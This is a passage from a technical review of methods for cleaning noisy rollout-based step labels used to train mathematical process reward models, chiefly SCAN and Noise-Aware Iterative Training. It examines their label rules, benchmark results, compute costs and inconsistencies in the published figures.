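The same model acts as generator and completer, so the solutions that measure self-confidence also supply the training data.

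The selection mainly removes false negatives. Ding and colleagues do not state the cut-off they used for training, but in their analysis of ProcessBench they treat self-confidence of 0.75 or more as high. If a correct step leaves a success rate of 0.75 unchanged, all eight rollouts from it fail about once in 65,000 cases.

False positives are different, because a completer that usually solves a question can often recover from mistakes in a solution to it. High self-confidence also makes wrong solutions scarce. A question with a self-confidence of 0.95 yields only about three in 64 attempts. Ding and colleagues had this problem when they added GSM8K questions, which improved the PRM somewhat but required more computation than MATH questions because the model made fewer errors.

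The SCAN-Base and SCAN-Pro datasets both use the 7,500 MATH training questions. SCAN-Base has 101,000 samples, all from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. SCAN-Pro adds about 26,000 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 71,000 from Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, for 197,000 in total.

### Softer labels just before the first error

On questions with high self-confidence, rollout labels that misplace an error usually put it slightly too late. SCAN therefore treats the steps just before the predicted first error as doubtful. Write $\hat{p}_t$ for the share of successful rollouts from step $t$, and $\hat{t}$ for the first step with none. The SCAN label is

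$$y_t^{\text{SCAN}} = \begin{cases} \min(\hat{p}_t / p_0,\ 1) & \text{if } \hat{t} - t \le d, \\ \mathbb{1}[\hat{p}_t > 0] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ding and colleagues set the tolerance distance $d$ to 2, so the two steps before the predicted error get soft labels and earlier steps keep their hard label of 1.

Suppose a solution goes wrong at step 4, but the completer can still sometimes repair it until step 6. The completer's self-confidence on the question is 0.5. The rollout counts are made up.

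| Step | Correct? | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | No | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hard labels would teach the PRM that steps 4 and 5 are correct. Ordinary soft labels would avoid that, but they would also give steps 1 to 3, which are correct, labels between 0.375 and 0.625. SCAN keeps the labels for the early steps at 1 and gives the two wrong steps lower ones. At step 4, two of eight completions succeed, a rate of 0.25, and dividing that by 0.5 gives a label of 0.5.

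The rule lowers the labels of correct steps when the rollouts have located the first error correctly. If the first error really were at step 6, steps 4 and 5 would be correct but still get 0.5 and 0.25. The rule also misses errors that the rollouts detect three or more steps late. If the first error were at step 3, that step would keep its hard label of 1, because it is three steps before the predicted error.

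*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* treats positive labels backed by few successful rollouts as the least reliable. These labels are likely to be common just before the step where every rollout fails, which gives some independent support for softening labels there.

Every label is hard when $d$ is 0 and soft when $d$ is the length of the solution. Ding and colleagues report that very small and very large values both introduce noise, and that $d = 2$ was a good compromise.

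### When is it right to divide by self-confidence?

Ding and colleagues want a step to get the same label from a strong completer as from a weak one. They divide the completer's success rate by its self-confidence to approximate the score a perfect annotator would give. They call this confidence-wise reweighting, although it changes the labels rather than the weight of each example in the loss.

This is exact if the completer's weakness lowers its success rate by the same factor at every step. It works well for a correct step that leaves the success rate unchanged, because the ratio is then 1 for any completer. It works less well for wrong steps. Suppose the strong and weak completers from the earlier example each have a self-confidence equal to their success rate from the correct step.

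| Completer | Correct step, before → after | Incorrect step, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.56 |
| Weak | 0.1 → 1 | 0.02 → 0.2 |

After the division, the completers' scores match for the correct step but not for the incorrect one, because the completers differ in how often they repair mistakes. A single number per question cannot correct for both the ability to solve the question and the ability to repair mistakes.

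The division also never lowers a label, because self-confidence is at most 1. It compensates for a completer that fails too often but makes false positives slightly worse. The risk is greatest late in a solution. If the success rate had risen well above $p_0$ before the error, a wrong step can get the maximum label, as it can under Sun and colleagues' ratio rule.

The cap at 1 also adds a small downward bias. A correct step with a success rate of 0.5, on a question with a self-confidence of 0.5, should get a label of 1. With eight rollouts, its label averages 0.86, because the cap lowers estimates above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged.

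The effect of the division depends on the cut-off. If SCAN kept only questions with self-confidence of at least 0.75, the division could raise a label by at most a third, and a question with a self-confidence of 0.5, as in the example, would be left out of the training set. The division matters more when the cut-off is lower or when a dataset mixes completers, and Ding and colleagues report that it was particularly effective in the second case.

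Xie and colleagues call SCAN the work closest to their own, but object that it cleans labels only across the rollouts of a fixed policy. The objection also applies to SCAN-Pro. It uses three completers, but each one labels only its own solutions, so no other model's rollouts are used to check whether a given step was repaired.

### How much cleaner are the labels?

Ding and colleagues had no human labels for their training data, so they measured noise on ProcessBench. The share of noisy solutions fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

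The Qwen model's labels were slightly cleaner than the Llama model's before SCAN but clearly noisier afterwards. This is probably because many of the Qwen model's mistakes were late labels on questions it usually solves, and selecting for high self-confidence keeps those questions. The Llama model's late labels were spread more evenly, so the selection could remove more of them. A stronger completer is therefore not necessarily the better choice for SCAN.

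These figures probably overstate how much the labels improved, because they compare all the solutions with a cleaned set that favours easier questions. About 48% of the GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench are error-free, compared with 24% of the Omni-MATH ones, and error-free solutions to easy questions are simple to label correctly. Some of the fall would appear even if no label changed. Ding and colleagues also do not say whether labels count as clean when they place an error within the tolerance distance.

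ProcessBench is also an imperfect stand-in for the training data because other models wrote most of its solutions, while SCAN's completer continues its own. A model may be less likely to correct its own mistakes than another model's, so the training data may contain fewer repairs than the test suggests.

### What the trained PRM can do

The PRMs trained on SCAN data start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Each cell below gives ProcessBench accuracy on flawed solutions, then on error-free ones, then F1.

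| Part | SCAN-Base | SCAN-Pro | Human labels, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.1 / 81.9 / 73.8 | 72.9 / 90.7 / 80.9 | 53.1 / 95.3 / 68.2 |
| MATH | 55.6 / 69.5 / 61.7 | 58.6 / 73.6 / 65.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 / 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.9 / 45.4 / 45.2 | 44.2 / 47.8 / 45.9 | 35.7 / 87.3 / 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 41.6 / 52.7 / 46.5 | 37.8 / 53.1 / 44.2 | 29.8 / 86.3 / 44.3 |
| Average F1 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 56.5 |

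This is a strong result for a method that uses no human step labels and no judge. On every part of the benchmark, both SCAN models locate more errors than the human-labelled PRM but also raise more false alarms. On OlympiadBench, they flag more than half of the error-free solutions.

SCAN-Pro's overall lead comes from GSM8K, which has 400 of the 3,400 solutions but counts for a quarter of the average. On the other three parts, SCAN-Pro averages 51.8 and the PRM trained on human labels averages 52.5. The two models seem about equally good at finding first errors, with SCAN-Pro ahead on school problems and the human-label PRM ahead on OlympiadBench.

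In best-of-8 with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, SCAN-Base reached 69.1% and SCAN-Pro 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for the human-labelled PRM and 68.7% for majority voting. With solutions from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, SCAN-Base reached 56.6%, SCAN-Pro 57.2%, and the human-labelled PRM 56.3%.

These figures come from ranking each solution by its lowest step score. Ranking by the last step's score instead lowered SCAN-Pro from 70.1% to 68.9%, while SCAN-Base barely changed, going from 69.1% to 69.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PRMs trained on judge or human labels also did better with the lowest score, which suggests that SCAN-Pro's scores have come to reflect correctness more and success rates less.

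Ding and colleagues also sorted 60 ProcessBench errors by type. The PRM detected 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. The samples are small, but rollout labels should produce this pattern, since a completer can often continue from an unjustified claim and still reach the correct answer.

### What does the headline gain measure?

The abstract reports an improvement of 39.2 points on ProcessBench, from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 comes from prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model the PRM starts from, to act as a judge, not from a PRM trained on uncleaned labels.

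That model is an unusually poor judge. It approved between 88% and 100% of the error-free solutions in each part but located only 7% to 16% of the errors. In another of Ding and colleagues' tests, where the mathematics model scored 17.3 instead of 19.9, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 36.8 as a judge. Training on any reasonable step labels would probably produce much of the 39.2 points.

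A rougher but more relevant baseline is the 28.9 to 40.1 that Zhang et al. and Xie et al. got from uncleaned rollout labels. SCAN-Pro scores 19 to 30 points higher, but its solutions and completers also differ from theirs, not just the cleaning.

Ding and colleagues also describe the result as self-improvement, in which the 7-billion-parameter model generates its own training data, but that model produced only about 13% of the SCAN-Pro samples and none of SCAN-Base. More interestingly, a 1.5-billion-parameter completer can label data well enough to train a much better 7-billion-parameter PRM.

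Ding and colleagues tested the cleaning directly by starting with the SCAN-Pro data without any denoising and adding the techniques one at a time. Both best-of-8 and ProcessBench results improved with each addition, including soft labels near the error and division by self-confidence. The cleaned data also let the PRM keep improving during training instead of overfitting early.

A better estimate of self-confidence also helped. With the training set fixed at 30,000 samples, 128 solutions per question gave clearly better PRMs than 64. This is a little surprising, because at a self-confidence of 0.5 the standard error falls only from 0.06 to 0.04. Having more solutions to choose from may also have contributed.

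### Combining SCAN with a judge

The clearest numbers on what the cleaning adds come from a test by Ding and colleagues. They used consensus filtering to combine rollout labels with labels from QwQ-32B, and each PRM had about 100,000 samples.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned rollouts and judge | 69.0 | 52.5 |
| SCAN and judge | 70.3 | 60.8 |
| SCAN-Base, no judge | 69.1 | 56.8 |

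The cleaning added 8.3 points of F1 even after a judge had filtered the data, which suggests that the two methods do not remove exactly the same mistakes. SCAN alone also beat the judge alone by 4.3 points, so at this scale a developer might do well to clean the rollouts first.

The combination still scores far below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million samples after consensus filtering and which scores 73.5. Ding and colleagues think such PRMs remain ahead because the judge can point to the exact step, but the larger dataset probably also matters.

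### Does it really cost 6% as much?

Ding and colleagues claim that SCAN needs only 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling. They do not show the calculation, but a reduction of that size is plausible. Labelling a ten-step solution in full takes 80 rollouts. If four in five solutions reach the right answer and need no rollouts, the average falls to 16. If rollouts on the rest stop at step 6 on average, it falls to 9.6, or 12% of the original. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter completer instead of a larger one reduces the compute further.

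This leaves out the solutions needed to measure self-confidence. Ding and colleagues built SCAN-Base in four batches, two with 64 solutions per question and two with 128. If every batch covered all 7,500 questions, the model wrote about 2.9 million solutions to obtain 101,000 training samples. The 100% sample use they report for SCAN counts only the solutions they labelled with rollouts. It is still an advantage over consensus filtering, which discarded 60% of Zhang and colleagues' smaller set after they had run the rollouts.

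SCAN-Base took 174 GPU-hours. The full SCAN-Pro set took 375, or about two days on one machine with eight GPUs, which a university group could afford.

### The price of keeping easy questions

Selecting for high self-confidence trains the PRM mostly on questions a small model can already solve. This may explain why the 97,000 samples that SCAN-Pro adds to SCAN-Base helped mostly on problems like those already in the training set. They raised F1 by 7.1 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on MATH and 0.7 on OlympiadBench, but lowered it by 2.3 on Omni-MATH.

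The OlympiadBench score of 45.9, against 50.7 for human labels, fits the same explanation. SCAN-Pro found more of the errors there, so it scored lower only because it rejected more correct solutions. Its training data may contain too few correct steps that look difficult. PRM800K also covers only MATH problems, but its generator came from GPT-4, so its solutions probably include more correct work on the hardest problems.

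A stronger completer would bring harder questions above the cut-off, but it would also repair more mistakes on the easier ones. SCAN could use a different completer for each level of difficulty, and Ding and colleagues argue that self-confidence can measure whether a model suits a problem. But a lower limit alone does not test for a good match, because it accepts questions that are too easy for the completer. An upper limit would exclude the questions where repairs are most likely, along with many of the cleanest correct solutions.

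### Correct answers with wrong steps

SCAN cannot detect flawed steps in solutions that reach the correct final answer, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. It labels every step in these solutions as correct, so each solution with a flawed step adds at least one false positive to the training set. They chose not to check correct-answer solutions because rollouts on every step would take too much computation, and because they found less noise among apparently correct solutions when self-confidence was high.

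Ding and colleagues print an example that reaches the right answer despite a false step. The problem asks for all positive integers with $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = (abc)^2$. The solution tries $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, gets $c^3 - 4c^2 + 9 = 0$, and correctly finds $c = 3$. Later it tries $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, gets the same equation, and says it is already known to have no positive integer solutions. The solution has already listed the right triples by then, so the mistake doesn't change the answer, and the paper presents it as the one correct response out of eight. SCAN would probably exclude this question because its self-confidence is low. On an easier question, the same kind of mistake would enter the training set as a correct step.

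## Can a reward model refine its own noisy labels?

A PRM trained on noisy labels may still score some mislabelled steps correctly. Iterative self-refinement relies on this. Developers train a PRM, use it to rescore its own training steps, change the labels that conflict with its scores, and train it again. This method needs neither a judge nor an estimate of how often the completer solves each question.

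### Networks learn patterns first and errors later

The idea comes from research on image classification. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces it to two findings. Early experiments showed that neural networks can memorise a whole dataset even with random labels. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns from clean examples first and fit the contradictory labels later. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a network that at first predicted the true class of many mislabelled images, but later learned their wrong labels. The paper proves that simple linear models go through the same two phases.

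If early predictions are often better than the labels, a developer can use them to correct the labels. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021; not the Alibaba team) introduces an algorithm for this called progressive label correction. It trains a classifier briefly on the noisy labels, then flips a label only where the classifier predicts the other class with very high confidence. It retrains and repeats until no more labels change, then lowers the required confidence slightly.

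The known weakness of methods that let a network correct its own training labels is self-confirmation. A network that has learned a mistake predicts it confidently, replaces correct labels that contradict it, and then trains on the wrong labels.

Systematic errors make this more likely, because a network can learn them as patterns. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labelling errors with artificial errors at the same rate on a standard set of small images. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, which the paper attributes to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images. Rollout errors are probably systematic too, since a completer tends to fail on the same kinds of problem and repair the same kinds of mistake.

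### Noise-Aware Iterative Training

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues applied self-refinement to PRMs and called the method Noise-Aware Iterative Training. They start from labels their judge has already corrected and rely on iterative training to repair the remaining false negatives.

1. Train a PRM on the corrected hard labels. This is stage 0.
2. Use the PRM to score every step in the training set.
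3. Replace a step's label with the PRM's score if the two differ by more than a threshold $\tau$.
4. Train on the new labels, then repeat from the second item with a smaller threshold.

Stages 1 to 3 use thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Write $y_t^{(i)}$ for the label of step $t$ at stage $i$ and $r_t^{(i)}$ for the score of the PRM trained on those labels. The update is

$$y_t^{(i+1)} = \begin{cases} r_t^{(i)} & \text{if } |\,y_t^{(i)} - r_t^{(i)}\,| > \tau_{i+1}, \\ y_t^{(i)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

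The table shows three steps at each stage, with invented scores. The first is a correct calculation in a hard problem, and all eight rollouts from it failed. The second is a false claim that a triangle is right-angled, but the completer usually ignores it and reaches the right answer. The third is a valid but unusual move, such as squaring an equation before isolating its root.

| Step | First label | Score → label, τ = 0.3 | Score → label, τ = 0.2 | Score → label, τ = 0.1 |
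|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 0 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| False claim | 1 | 0.88 → 1 | 0.90 → 1 | 0.93 → 1 |
| Valid but unusual move | 1 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

The PRM fixes the first label because many similar calculations in its training data were labelled correct. It keeps the second label, a false positive, because it has learned to score such claims as correct. The third label was right at the start, but the PRM has low confidence in the step and gradually changes the label to a wrong one.

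Progressive label correction would have kept the third label, since a score of 0.60 is not confident. Xie and colleagues' rule measures how far the PRM's score is from the label, although they describe their refinement as based on the PRM's confidence. Even a score of 0.5, which means the PRM is completely uncertain whether a step is correct, is far enough from either hard label to trigger a replacement.

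A replaced label also has little effect at first. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the PRM's logit is $r_t - y_t$, which is zero when the label $y_t$ equals the score $r_t$. If training continues from the same model, replacing a label is therefore initially much like deleting it. Part of the benefit may come from no longer training on doubtful labels, whether or not the new labels are better.

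### Reported gains

The 7-billion-parameter PRM's average ProcessBench F1 rose from 44.3 with the corrected labels to 57.4 after the last stage. The abstract's gain of up to 27 points is measured from 30.4, the score of the PRM trained on uncorrected rollout labels. By these figures, the judge's correction contributed 13.9 points and the iterative training 13.1. The final score is about the same as the 56.5 of the Alibaba team's PRM, which was trained on human labels, and slightly below the 59.1 that Ding and colleagues reached with SCAN.

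Xie and colleagues also report that F1 rose between stage 0 and stage 3, from 64.3 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 48.5 to 64.6 on MATH. The gains became smaller in the later stages, and the researchers conclude that the early stages corrected most of the recoverable noise and that the method converges stably.

This slowdown shows only that the PRM and its labels agree, because the update rule would produce it even if many labels were still wrong. After the last relabelling, every label is within 0.1 of the PRM's score, so training on the labels can hardly change the PRM any further.

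Best-of-8 accuracy rose with all four generators, which are general-purpose Qwen2.5 models.

| Generator | Majority voting | Rollout labels | Corrected labels | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 66.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| 7B | 72.1 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| 14B | 75.8 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| 32B | 75.1 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |

Iterative training added 1.2 to 2.2 points. With three generators, the refined PRM beat majority voting by 0.1 to 1.4 points. With the 32-billion-parameter generator, however, using the PRM to choose among eight solutions scored below the 77.9% reached by greedy decoding, which writes a single solution by always taking the most likely next token.

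When Xie and colleagues increased the training set from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions, their method's F1 rose from 57.2 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 44.6 to 64.6 on MATH. They attribute most of the remaining gap with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5 overall, to that model's larger training set. They may be right, but their largest training set was less than a tenth of that model's 1.5 million samples. In the Alibaba tests, adding more data with uncleaned rollout labels stopped helping somewhere below 860,000 samples, and labels that keep some of the completer's bias might also reach a limit.

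### Which errors can the rounds remove?

The method works best when few labels are wrong to begin with, and Xie and colleagues assume that little noise remains after the judge's correction. But in their comparison with PRM800K, the corrected labels match the human ones on only about 70% of steps, which suggests that more noise remains than they assume.

The table applies the rule to four groups of steps with different kinds of error, using hard labels from eight rollouts and leaving out the judge. The calculation assumes that a PRM cannot tell the steps in a group apart, so its score for all of them settles at the group's average label.

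| Group | Score, stage 0 | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, success rate 0.3 | 0.94 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Correct, success rate 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Wrong, success rate 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| Wrong, success rate 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

In the first group, 6% of the labels are 0. Each differs from the score of 0.94 by more than 0.3, so the rule replaces it with 0.94, and the group's average rises to almost 1. This corrects false negatives, as intended. In the third group, the same process removes the 17% of labels that were right, and the PRM then scores the wrong steps as almost certainly correct.

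In the second group, the labels 0 and 1 both differ from 0.57 by more than 0.3, so the rule replaces every label with 0.57 and the score stops changing. The wrong steps in the third group start out scoring 0.26 higher than these correct steps and end up scoring more than 0.4 higher.

The rounds therefore act like a majority vote among steps that the PRM treats as similar. They remove sampling error, where an individual label departs from what the completer usually does, but they preserve or strengthen the completer's bias, because that bias can make most of the labels in a group wrong.

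The theory behind progressive label correction has a similar limit. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* proves that, given unlimited data and some further assumptions, its algorithm ends up agreeing with the best possible classifier on nearly all inputs. The noise can be arbitrarily high for ambiguous inputs, but it has to disappear for clear ones. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a step is correct, given its text. For steps with $\eta$ well above one half, the false negative rate must satisfy

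$$f_- \le c_1(1-\eta)^{1+c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. A matching condition limits false positives when $\eta$ is low.

Rollout labels violate this condition. The calculation 4 × 3 = 12 is certainly correct, so $\eta = 1$ and the formula allows no false negatives, whatever the constants. But if it is the first step of a problem that the completer solves one time in ten, eight rollouts will all fail and label it 0 with probability 0.43.

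A real PRM can do better than the calculation with groups suggests, because it starts from a language model that can already do mathematics. It may detect a false claim even if most similar claims in its training data are labelled 1. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained a PRM without any labels, using only the judgements of its general-purpose 14-billion-parameter base model. This PRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench. Its average of 48.4 is higher than the 44.3 that Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM reached with corrected rollout labels, though the larger base model may explain the difference.

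That method also risked confirming its own labels. It scores proposed error positions for several solutions together, using each labelled solution as an example for the next. The combined score could become very high when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the errors were, so the team had to add a correction.

### Are the repaired labels the false negatives?

Xie and colleagues say the iterative training particularly addresses false negatives. Correcting these labels should make a PRM flag fewer correct steps, so accuracy on error-free solutions should rise. The results for their 1.5-billion-parameter PRM do not show this rise. Each cell gives ProcessBench accuracy on flawed solutions, then on error-free ones.

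| Part | Rollout labels | Corrected labels | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.7 / 89.3 | 39.5 / 76.2 | 51.4 / 77.3 |
| MATH | 17.2 / 76.9 | 31.7 / 70.4 | 36.8 / 68.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 11.4 / 65.9 | 17.1 / 57.6 | 16.5 / 54.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 8.1 / 49.3 | 16.9 / 47.6 | 19.5 / 50.9 |

The improvement from iterative training came from flawed solutions, where average accuracy rose from 26% to 31%. Average accuracy on error-free solutions stayed at about 63%. It had been 70% with uncorrected rollout labels, so iterative training did not reverse the drop that the judge's correction seems to have caused. On OlympiadBench, where false negatives should be common, accuracy fell slightly on both kinds of solution.

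The printed examples support the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues present the correct conversion of 212 from base 3 as a false negative that iterative training repaired. The fully refined PRM scored this step 89.1 out of 100, but the PRM trained on the judge's labels, before any iteration, had already scored it 90.6.

In the solution that treats 481 as prime, the judge's correction had already more than halved the score of the false step, and iterative training lowered it further, from 42.6 to 35.8. The scores of the following steps, which rely on the false claim, also fell by 4 to 8 points. Here the training reinforced a correction already in the labels, as a majority vote would when most labels are right.

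### Missing controls

Xie and colleagues did not apply the iterative training to uncorrected rollout labels in the main comparison or the appendices. We therefore don't know whether self-refinement works without a judge, or how well it works with the full amount of rollout noise.

Their comparison may not give the PRMs equal training either. The refined PRM gets one pass through the data per stage, or four in total, and they do not say how many the other PRMs got. If the others got only one, some of the 13.1 points could come from longer training. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Ding and colleagues found that extra passes over noisy labels led to rapid overfitting. Training a PRM for four passes on unchanged corrected labels would settle the question. Training another with the labels that the rule replaces deleted instead would show whether the new labels add anything.

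A more direct test could inject known errors, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* did. When it swapped 20% of its correct solutions for flawed ones, its PRM's ProcessBench F1 fell from 64.31 to 61.95. A similar test of iterative training could count how many wrong labels the PRM repaired and how many right ones it damaged, because the experimenters would know which labels they had corrupted. The injected errors would have to depend on the completer and the problem, since random errors would be much easier to repair.

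No other team appears to have replicated the result. Xie and colleagues tested the refined PRMs only on ProcessBench accuracy and best-of-8 selection, and lacked the computing power to try the PRMs in reinforcement learning. Their largest PRM has 7 billion parameters.

### Figures that do not match

Several of the published F1 scores differ from the harmonic mean of the two accuracies printed beside them. The largest difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM is on GSM8K with corrected labels, where accuracies of 39.5% and 76.2% give an F1 of 52.0, but the published score is 43.5. Recalculating all twelve scores changes how much of the gain can be attributed to each part of the method.

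| Labels, 1.5B PRM | Average F1 as published | Average F1 from the accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| Corrected | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| After stage 3 | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The judge's correction added 6.4 points and the iterative training added 6.6, based on the published scores. Recalculating the scores raises the correction's gain to 10.3 points and lowers the iterative training's gain to 4.0.

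The 7-billion-parameter results have a similar problem. Stage 0 trains on the corrected labels without refinement, so its scores should match those of the PRM trained on corrected labels in the main comparison. That PRM's accuracies give an F1 of 70.0 on GSM8K and 54.6 on MATH, but the stage-by-stage results start from 64.3 and 48.5. Iteration adds 13.6 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on MATH if measured from the lower starting scores, but 7.9 and 10.0 if measured from the higher ones.

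The discussion of training set size also gives an Omni-MATH score of 57.4, the same as the four-part average. If that score were correct, the average and the reported GSM8K and MATH scores would imply a score of only 29.7 on OlympiadBench. The average was probably printed in place of the Omni-MATH score.

It is also unclear which problems were used for training. Xie and colleagues say they took them from the training splits of GSM8K, MATH-500 and PRM800K, but MATH-500 is normally a set of 500 test problems. If some test problems entered the training data, the absolute scores could be too high. The comparison between the three kinds of labels would be less affected, because all three PRMs were trained on the same solutions.

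Despite these inconsistencies, the improvement appears in both model sizes and with every generator. But they make the even split between correction and iteration unreliable, and most of the smaller PRM's gain seems to come from the judge.

### Self-labelling in other reward models

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Gan, Zhou and colleagues give independent but indirect evidence about self-labelling. They trained PRMs on a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K. For one version, they added the PRM's own predictions as labels for steps it scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. For another, they added the known outcome of each extra solution as a label for its last step. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

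| Test | Human labels only | Plus self-labels | Plus outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*N*, six generators | 69.1 | 66.1 | 73.6 |
| Beam search on MATH-500 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, six benchmarks | 59.0 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

The beam search row is for the 4-billion-parameter PRM with 12 continuations per partial solution. Across two PRM sizes, two benchmarks and three search widths, self-labels improved beam search in 11 of 12 cases.

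However, self-labels made best-of-*N* worse. With four of the six generators, the self-labelled PRM's picks were within 0.2 points of the accuracy of a single sampled solution. It may have given nearly every final step the same score, which would leave it with no useful way to choose between solutions. In reinforcement learning, it did better than the PRM with human labels alone, but ordinary training on final answers reached 63.0% without any PRM.

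This experiment used self-labels to extend a small set of clean labels, while Xie and colleagues used them to replace noisy ones. But strict confidence limits did not prevent the problem in best-of-*N*, and outcome labels were better in all three tests. A team with known answers, which any team using rollouts has, should probably add outcome labels before trying self-labels.

Other methods use a model's past predictions as well as its latest one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning where some reference answers are wrong. The paper's method replaces a reference answer with the policy's most common answer only if that answer's share has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the training so far.

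The test used 800 mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter policy. When half the reference answers were replaced with text the policy would hardly ever write, the method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. When a tenth were replaced, it raised accuracy from 44.5% to 44.9%.

Reference text that the policy never writes can waste training, but it cannot cause a wrong solution to be rewarded. Yang and colleagues therefore also used the policy's own wrong answers as references, and report an average gain of 3.9 points across noise levels from 10% to 90%. These errors are more like those in rollout labels, but they are still artificial. Their theory assumes that the policy initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong reference. The corresponding assumption for a PRM, that it initially gives the true label a higher probability than the false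 one, fails for the false positives it has already learned.

*ConsistRM* (2026) uses a similar check to train generative reward models on their own preferences. It builds each new label from the model's current preference and a record of its labels from earlier rounds, so one unusual judgement has less influence. This should help with random fluctuations, but a mistake the model makes every time will still pass the check.

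Another approach accounts for label errors in the training objective. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) uses a table that gives the probability of each observed label for each true label. The model predicts the true label, the table converts this into a prediction of the observed label, and training compares that prediction with the label in the data. The method then corrects the observed labels by blending them with the model's predictions.

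Suppose the labels on hard problems have a false negative rate of 0.4 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and a PRM thinks that a step is correct with probability 0.95. The predicted probability of a label of 1 is then

$$0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.575.$$

If the observed label is 0, the loss is 0.86, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would give 3.00. The PRM can keep its high score for the step without a large penalty, because a 0 is unsurprising for a correct step on such a problem. For rollout labels, a developer would need to estimate separate error rates for different levels of difficulty, using at least some steps with trusted labels.

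*DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) treats each function in a computer program as a step and tries to correct the rollout labels using meta-learning, in which one training process adjusts another. If the adjusting process can check its changes against trustworthy results, such as whether the finished program passes its tests, it has evidence that a PRM relabelling its own data lacks.
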